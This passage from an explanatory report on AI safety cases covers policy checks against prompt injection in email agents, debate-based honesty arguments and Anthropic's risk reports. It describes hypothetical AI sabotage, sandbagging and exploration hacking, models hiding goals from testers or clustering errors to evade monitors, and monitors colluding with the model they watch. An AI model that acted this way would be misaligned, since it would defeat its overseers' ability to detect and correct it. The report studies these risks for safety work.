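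InfoQ (2026) reports a subtler problem from Dogwood's release. Suppose a policy limits total transfers to $5,000 and adds up only the completed ones. If the agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once, the gateway permits all three because none has completed when it checks the others. The policy has to add up requested transfers instead.

The systems described here guarantee quite different things:

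| System | What it guarantees | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan, and each tool call satisfies the policy | Correct labels, and an interpreter with known gaps |
| LLMbda | Secret data does not affect what outsiders can see, except through whether the program finishes | Developers label every source correctly and put checks on sensitive tools |
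| VeriGuard | The policy function meets its stated conditions for every input | A language model wrote the conditions and extracts the inputs |
| AWS's policy engine | Each call through the gateway gets the decision that the rules prescribe | The agent has no way around the gateway |

### Harm that the policy permits

These guarantees do not make every permitted action harmless. In the email example, the document's name came from the same notes as Bob's address. An attacker could leave the address alone and change the document's name, so that the assistant sends Bob a list of everyone's salaries. A policy that checks only recipients would permit this, so the engineers would need another rule about who may read each document.

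Most policies also do not cover text shown to the user. Garby and colleagues report that in one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, the agent only displayed text, quoting hotel reviews word for word. But a summary that repeats an attacker's false claim about a hotel could still mislead a reader. In the other successful attack, a tampered document directed a payment, as in the two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' own agent.

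Asking the user to approve doubtful actions helps only if the user pays attention. Willison warns that people who receive constant requests start to approve everything. The engineers can reduce requests by adding to the list of known addresses, but the agent can then send files to those addresses without approval.

The policy may be wrong, especially if a language model translated it from a company handbook. According to *NOMOS* (2026), an enforcement layer without judgement will execute a policy's defects exactly as written. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated agents' instructions into Cedar and covered substantially more of a medical benchmark's written rules than earlier hand-coded policies had, but wider coverage does not establish that each rule is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that existing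 methods usually leave the translation to a model whose output nobody validates, so the policy is not guaranteed to be correct.

### Guardrails as layers of protection

Developers often call such checks "guardrails", a word that can suggest more protection than the checks provide. By the start of 2025, guardrails came up often enough in discussions of AI risk that the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published a white paper on them. Engineers can treat guardrails as layers of protection in a safety case, which must then state the hazard each layer addresses, give evidence that the layer works, and explain what happens when it fails.

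The chemical industry, which has long used layers of protection, counts a layer towards reducing a risk only if it works independently of the others. Suppose a model obeys 5% of injected instructions and the policy wrongly permits 2% of the resulting calls. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks succeed (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). But an attacker who knows the policy would ask only for actions that it permits, and the success rate could then approach 5%.

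The layers may also share a weakness, as the taxiing aircraft's network did with a monitor that used the same camera. In VeriGuard, the model that extracts the addresses reads the same text as the agent, so one injected instruction might mislead both. Cedar can avoid this for some facts. In AWS's example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the language model can't alter.

### Checking which software and model are running

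A company could show a regulator a certified assistant and then run a different one. Hardware attestation is the cheaper way to detect this:

1. A protected part of the processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software as it loads. To cover the whole assistant, the fingerprint must include the policy and the model's weights.
2. The regulator sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key whose certificate comes from the manufacturer.
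3. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the certified release. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old report.

In tests on Nvidia's H100 chip, the protected mode typically slowed language models by less than 10%. But the regulator has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secret keys from some processors by tampering with the hardware. An attestation report also describes only one machine, so the company could send some requests to another unless users' software requires an encrypted connection to a machine that has passed the check.

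A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that output from that input, without revealing the weights. This takes far more computation, because the proof must cover every step of the calculation, and a model with 13 billion parameters performs roughly 26 billion operations per token. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model of that size. A hundredfold speedup would still add about nine seconds to each pass, and frontier models are probably much larger.

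For the email assistant, the regulator may not need a proof about the model. The safety argument already treats the model as untrusted, so it depends on the identity of the policy, the interpreter and the gateway. These are ordinary programs, which attestation can cover with little overhead. The model's identity matters for claims based on tests of the model, such as how often it follows injected instructions.

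### A fragment of the safety case

A company might claim that one release of its assistant, in ordinary office use, never emails a company file to an address outside an approved list.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every email from the assistant passes through the gateway | Network rules that close other routes; attempts by testers to get around them | A newly added tool can send email by itself |
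| The policy permits files to go only to approved addresses, after any sequence of actions | **A machine-checked proof**; a review of the theorem by security staff | The theorem leaves out one of the assistant's tools |
| The gateway checks the address that the mail server will use | Tests with nicknames, aliases and forwarding rules | An approved mailing list has outside members |
| The gateway carries out the policy correctly | Verification of its code; tests with simultaneous requests | The code handles an unusual address format wrongly |
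| The list contains only suitable recipients | Regular reviews by the people who own the files | A former supplier is still on it |
| The certified release is the one running | An attestation report at each start | Someone with physical access has extracted the chip's key |

The company might fix the mailing-list problem by excluding lists from the approved addresses, and accept physical tampering with the chip as a residual doubt if the machine is in a guarded data centre. If the engineers add a tool, they have to extend the theorem and retest the gateway, but they can replace the language model without changing the proof.

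*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a safety case around the whole system and considering safety alongside other ethical issues, such as privacy. This fragment would be one branch of such a safety case, and the company would need separate arguments about sending the wrong document to an approved person, misleading text on the user's screen, and irreversible actions such as deleting files.

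## A safety case for honest AI built on a theorem about debate

A policy can stop an assistant from emailing a file to the wrong address, but not from writing a false research report. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and is so capable that people can't easily judge its work. It might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Earlier sketches of safety cases for frontier AI mostly argued that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that outside controls contain it. Buhl and colleagues instead argue that training has made the model honest, with a theorem as their central evidence.

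The research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model advises staff but can't run code, and it would need a separate but similar safety argument.

The safety case rests on four main claims:

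1. Training has brought the model close to the equilibrium of a debate game, where neither player could do better by changing strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the company uses the model.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

"Honest" here means giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues left some of the evidence boxes blank and conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

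### How a weak judge can supervise strong players

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the debate game. Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, receive a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A weaker judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

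Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. In each round, Alice has to split the disputed range and give a count for each half, and Bob challenges one of the two counts.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
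| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that 9 = 3 × 3, and Alice loses. The halves have to add up to the total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to challenge. The judge tests one number instead of 16. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of a billion numbers needs about 30 rounds.

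The same method can settle a dispute about any long computation that has no random steps. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe the range of questions that debate can settle. Let H be a check that the judge can perform in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question q.

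| Who takes part | Formula | Problems the judge can supervise |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | H(q) | P: problems with a fast solution |
| Alice offers evidence x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems whose solutions are fast to check |
| Bob replies once, with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, a larger class |
| Alice and Bob alternate for many rounds | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE: problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |

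Here ∃x means "there is some x" and stands for a move by Alice. ∀y means "for every y" and stands for Bob's reply, since Alice's move succeeds only if no reply defeats it. PSPACE is a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. But the theorem assumes that both players play perfectly, however much computation this takes.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) assumes more realistic players. In its protocols, the honest player needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. For example, a model could draft a whole contract, and a person would have to read only a few sentences. The researchers also formalised one of the main theorems in Lean. However, the player has to write out the entire argument in a form people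 could check, whereas in the prime-counting debate Alice only had to give details for the part that Bob disputed.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the prime-counting debate because he could tell which half was false, but this is not always possible. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both players that the number is not prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but can only guess which, so nine times out of ten he challenges a true claim and loses.

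Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The problem arose in experiments with human debaters, and Beth Barnes described it in 2020. A model trained by debate could learn to win this way.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. Alice, now called the prover, still divides the argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. Alice then selects a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. If Alice says "too low", the payoff when a judge settles the subclaim is

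(1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false) − Bob's probability.

If Alice says "too high", the sign is reversed. In the example, Bob gives each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90%. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. The subclaim is true nine times out of ten, which earns Alice 0.1, and false once in ten, which costs 0.9. On average Alice gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

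Alice can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate either. The full protocol has several rounds and also rewards Alice for agreeing with Bob's opening estimate of the answer, so a false answer usually earns less than a true one. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob gives misleading probabilities, an honest Alice can recover all earlier losses once the deception is discovered.

The theorem is about an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as possible. If neither could improve its payoff by as much as a fraction ε of the reward for honest play, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. For example, if ε is 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the earlier theorem, which shows that a safety case also needs evidence that its proofs are right.

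The theorem has two main conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in the honest argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's probability is wrong by at most δ, the conclusion's probability is wrong by at most ρδ, for some modest number ρ.

Two arguments might each have nine subclaims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the first argument's conclusion needs all nine, as in a chain of deductions, its chance of failing can reach 9 × 5% = 45%, so ρ is 9. If the second argument's conclusion follows the majority of nine drug trials, it fails only when at least five are wrong. The expected number of wrong trials is 0.45, so the chance of five or more is at most 0.45/5 = 9%, and ρ is 1.8.

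Stability also makes training practical. With nine subclaims at each of three levels, Bob would need about 9³ = 729 debates to catch one flaw if he challenged subclaims at random. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ³, which is about 6 for the trials.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable one, so instability makes the method less useful but not unsafe. However, if developers make arguments stable by counting many pieces of evidence as votes, as in the drug trials, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. It would count nine trials as nine votes even if they all relied on the same faulty instrument.

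Another concern is how much work Bob must do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as comparable to Alice's, but their bound grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. With nine subclaims, the bound includes a factor of at least 2¹⁸, or about 260,000. A trained model might need far less work, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### From the theorem to deployment

The theorem supports only two of the steps that Buhl and colleagues need.

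| Step in the argument | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium | The debate theorem | **Proved**, under its conditions |
| Training has stopped improving the players | Training records; spot checks of answers | Testable |
| The players have not avoided better strategies | None yet | Assumed |
| A debate gives nearly the same result as examining every argument | The debate theorem | **Proved**, under its conditions |
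| Examining every argument leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Assumed |
| The judge has no large systematic bias | Trial debates | Partly tested |
| The arguments that matter are stable | None yet | Assumed |
| Honesty persists in use | Continued training | Follows if the training works |
| The company can tolerate the remaining errors | Analysis of possible attacks; a calculation | Argued for one limited use |

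The weakest part of the safety case is probably the claim that training reaches the equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough Bob exists, but their method for constructing one uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. Real training might settle on something worse. Developers can see when the players stop improving, but that may only mean that a model has avoided certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never try a certain type of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

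Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests for exploration hacking. In one, the developers keep Alice fixed and train Bob further to win. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Alice was probably not holding back. The researchers don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap. They also say their view that exploration hacking is the main danger at this step is mostly a hunch.

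People can't test the second claim, about wrong answers, directly because they would need to know the right answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each line of argument. This process would be far too large to run. The theorem connects a single debate to it, but someone still has to show that the process finds the truth.

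An experienced researcher may know that an idea is promising without being able to prove it step by step, so debate might reject good ideas. More seriously, Alice might use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. Graydon's Desert Bank example does this with the word "bank", so a valid proof concludes that the bank is beside a river. The judge sees only the last subclaim in the debate and may never notice the change in meaning. Some debate protocols allow cross-examination to catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

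Judges also make mistakes. Random errors should average out over many debates, but the model would learn to exploit a bias that judges share. Developers could measure judges' errors on mathematics questions with known answers, though the results might not apply to questions about research strategy. In practice, the judge would usually be another model trained to imitate people, so the safety case would also need evidence that it does this accurately. That model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the players.

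To keep the model honest in use, the company would continue to hold debates about the model's answers and actions, and regularly retrain it on the results. Because training would never end, behaving well only during training would have no advantage. But retraining corrects a mistake only after the model has made it, so the method suits only uses in which a few mistakes cannot do serious harm.

The last claim is that the research agent is such a use. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if the model had chosen it to do as much damage as possible, but argue that sabotage would take many bad actions. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 5%, and sabotage needs 100 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is 50. If errors are independent, the chance of reaching 100 is less than 2 in a billion. But if errors cluster, half of all runs could contain 100 bad actions and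 the other half none, with the same average of 5%. A model that was trying to sabotage research would have a strong reason to cluster its errors, so a low average error rate is poor evidence against sabotage unless something limits the errors in each run.

The developers would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed them all. This helps against random mistakes by the judge, but a paper that exploited a bias could pass every time. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs. Neither measure deals fully with papers that mislead without saying anything false.

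The argument does not work for high-stakes uses, where a few errors could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues hope that AI in low-stakes settings could help with the research needed to make more dangerous systems safe.

The debate sketch covers training as well as deployment and was used to find gaps early, so it is less open than most to the criticism by Feakins and colleagues that work on frontier AI concentrates on deployment. However, it considers only three threats from the agent (research sabotage, malicious code and escape from the data centre) and works through only the first.

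### What the experiments found

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that could see only a few pixels, and two agents with opposing answers chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later researchers tested debates in ordinary language, often comparing them with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate in debates than with a consultant assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. In consultancies with human participants, many errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

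These results are only partly relevant to the safety case. Buhl and colleagues note that debate helped when the players had information that the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read. The same benefit did not appear when the players had little or no extra information. A research agent's main advantage over the judge would be its skill, so the experiments where debate helped tested an easier problem.

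*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports more recent experiments on harder material, with debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. The judges were 507 people in five experiments and language models in more than 40 others, and the analysis accounted for judges' prior beliefs. People corrected their judgements through debate, but the results for models were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). With over 40 experiments, chance could produce a couple of results as strong as the first, so neither is convincing on its own. But the overall pattern is a problem for the safety case, which relies on a model to stand in for human judges.

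The best form of debate may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% worse. The weakest judges most resemble people supervising a far more capable AI. However, the comparison used only one pair of models.

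Training depends on whether the judge rewards the right answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the rewards a weak judge gives after a debate, after a consultancy, and after seeing only the answer, and reports that debate helped. It also summarises 2025 research on four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

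Most of these experiments measure whether debate helps a judge. They provide little evidence about whether training reaches the equilibrium, which the theorem requires.

### Models that prove their own answers

Some answers don't need a debate because a program can check a proof of each one. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is right. People write the verifier and prove two properties of it:

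- Completeness: for every question, some honest prover can convince the verifier of the right answer.
- Soundness: for every question, no prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with a probability above a small limit s.

If a model convinces the verifier on a fraction β of questions, it must be right on at least β − s of them.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 84 and 30 it is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, −1 and 3:

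−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would work, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. The soundness error s is therefore zero.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

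| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and the steps for finding the proof | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Giving the right answer was much easier for the model than proving it. Even with the best method, about 2.6% of the answers were right but had no valid proof. A user would have to reject these or ask again, which is inconvenient but safe.

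Soundness holds for any model, even one with unlimited computing power that is trying to deceive the verifier. The user therefore doesn't have to show that training reached an equilibrium, that the model explored every strategy, or that it stays honest after deployment. The guarantee also covers each answer separately, whereas the debate theorem limits only the average error rate. The verifier would therefore reject each error even if the model clustered them.

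This approach is limited because someone has to write the verifier, which is the specification problem again. Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for a single task, and nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether an experiment supports its conclusion. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier instead, which could extend the idea to more tasks, but the verifier is then no longer proved sound. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that can consult an outside source of answers. In the debate theorems, human judgement is that source.

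Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The research agent would have to prove its mathematical claims in Lean, because a single wrong step can ruin a mathematical argument. Debate would be used for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

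## Risk reports and safety cases at frontier AI companies

The debate sketch concerns a future research agent, but frontier companies already have to decide how to use and release their current models. Some publish long arguments about the dangers. These arguments rely on tests, monitoring and staff judgement, and outside reviewers have begun to check them.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the arguments open to a developer into four kinds:

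- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe, even if it tried or someone tried to use it for one.
- Control: the model might be able to, but outside safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could get past the safeguards but would not, because it behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that the developers have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

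Developers would move down the list as their models become more capable. In a control argument, developers assume that the model may be working against them, and they usually rely on tests in which one team tries to get harmful actions past another team's safeguards. The debate sketch is an argument for trustworthiness. Deference remains hypothetical because someone would first have to show that the advisers are safe.

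### An inability case about cyberattacks

Inability is the simplest argument because the developer does not have to know what the model would choose to do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute, sets out such an argument for cyberattacks in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. The top claim is that the model lacks any ability that would create an unacceptable cyber risk, and the argument connects this claim to test results.

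Suppose a developer fills in the template for a novice who wants to attack a hospital:

| Step | Example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model: a way the harm could happen | A novice uses the model to break into the hospital's network | A skilled attacker gains more from the model than a novice does |
| Proxy task: something testable that the attacker would have to do | Write working attack code for a published software flaw | The novice buys the code and needs help with something else |
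| Evaluation setting | The model works alone with standard hacking tools | A person and the model succeed together where the model alone fails |
| Result | The model solves none of 40 tasks | Better tools or instructions would let the same model solve some |

If the 40 tasks are a fair sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. But at a rate just below 7.2%, an attacker who tries 100 independent targets would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore needs either many more tests or an argument that attackers cannot keep trying.

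Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough.

Inability arguments also stop holding as models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox, so the developer of such a model could hardly claim that it cannot find serious software flaws. The developer would have to show that safeguards keep attackers from using the ability.

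### Anthropic's February 2026 report as a safety case

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) first released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with an internal review and a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The first full version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, covers the whole company's activities instead of a single model. It rates the risks from sabotage by AI and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low with substantial uncertainty.

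Anthropic does not call the document a safety case, but the section on sabotage has the main parts of one. Its top claim is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to bring about a catastrophe by, for example, falsifying safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. Four claims support this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Similar earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use | This reasoning does not extend to very different future models |
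| Tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, study of the network's internals, monitoring, outside testing | Bad behaviour might appear only in situations nobody tested |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Auditors caught most of the models that researchers had made misbehave on purpose | Anthropic has not repeated all these exercises with its best models |
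| Opus 4.6 could hardly carry out an ambitious plan unnoticed | It is weak at long tasks and at complex reasoning without visible steps | The model might have underperformed deliberately, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely |

Anthropic considers none of the first three claims sufficient on its own to rule out dangerous goals. The claims also depend on each other. The second needs the third because a clean test result is weak evidence if the model can deceive the testers.

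The audits behind the third claim had mixed results. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly did poor research, which is among the dangers the report is meant to rule out. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent found all three sabotaging models and did not flag either of the two harmless ones.

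Anthropic also describes eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of later models or escaping from the company's computers. It assumes that these routes represent the danger well enough for a strong case against each to provide reasonably high overall assurance, and an assumption of this kind is usually the weak point of a hazard list.

An automatic monitor reads at least 10% of the prompts that most Anthropic staff send to Claude's coding tool. Suppose a sabotage attempt involves 20 suspicious prompts and the monitor samples each one independently. It has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of reading at least one. If it recognises only half of the suspicious prompts it reads, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At that rate, an attempt that needs only one prompt would be caught 5% of the time. The argument therefore depends on sabotage requiring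 many steps. Anthropic says the argument does not cover widespread, simple misbehaviour such as doing safety research badly.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitors do not cover some internal uses or any external ones, and that nobody had tested the monitoring system from end to end. Because the monitor is itself a Claude model, it might share the blind spots of the model it watches or even cooperate with it. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts for such failures and found few important ones, but they read only a handful of transcripts from one of the main sabotage tests.

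The most telling doubt came from Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated business and which was not designed to measure alignment. The model behaved in mildly concerning ways that Anthropic would not have expected from its main alignment tests. This is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the inference from good test results to good behaviour elsewhere.

No formal proof supports any of the four claims, and a footnote shows why one would be hard to produce. Anthropic argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward seeking power, but a proof would need an exact definition of "narrow", and Anthropic knows of no satisfactory one. It therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each task from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power. No task scored above 18, apart from a few that the grader failed to assess. These scores are useful evidence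 for Anthropic's argument.

### A correct conclusion with a weak argument

The section on automated research makes an inability argument that is close to failing. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that power shifts abruptly or people lose control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate its research, but most of the company's automated tests could no longer support this claim. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. On another test, where a 300-fold speedup represented 40 hours of expert work, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster.

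The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. None thought it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to 17% of staff disagreeing. The respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

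In May, METR (2026) concluded that this section did not adequately support its claim. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public signs that the model had automated a field of research.

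An argument can thus fail even when its conclusion is true. This matters because a company will reuse the argument for its next model, for which the conclusion may be false. METR (2026) pointed out in an updated review that neither document covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, so the report was already out of date.

METR viewed the work on sabotage more favourably. It read an unredacted version of a separate report with nearly the same content as the February section, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

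One of METR's objections in May, which proved important, was that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it replaced researchers.

### The August report and the missing evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 runs to 186 pages and covers models the company had by 15 July, including one unreleased model. The rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It had introduced these filters in May 2025, so the gap was almost certainly open when the February report cited them as a safeguard.

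The argument about misalignment now has eight claims and resembles a risk calculation. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic considers how much harm to expect and whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe:

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
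| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of dangers is complete enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight.

If Claim 1 is false, several of the other claims weaken together. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic puts the chance of unknown, pervasive misalignment at 2% and the chance that safeguards fail to contain it at 40%, for a combined risk of 0.8%. If the model is better at hiding than Anthropic believes, the lack of warning signs is less reassuring and the monitors catch less, so both chances are higher. If they were 10% and 90%, the combined risk would be 9%, more than eleven times as high. Anthropic lists stronger covert abilities first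 among the section's limitations. The report also contains a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

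The section on automated research received much closer scrutiny. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The public August report acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

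The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that describing the result as about 2 would have been more informative than below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

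The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty. METR later estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic stated in its public report that it was below the threshold, but acknowledged only in the private one that nobody could be sure. In safety-case terms, it left a residual doubt out of the public version.

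METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk being assessed. METR was free to give its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public still has to trust METR's judgement, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

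On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI spreads its risk reporting across several documents. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI also publishes a system card with test results for each major model. These documents contain much of the evidence for a safety case, but OpenAI has not published a single argument that connects this evidence to a conclusion about risk.

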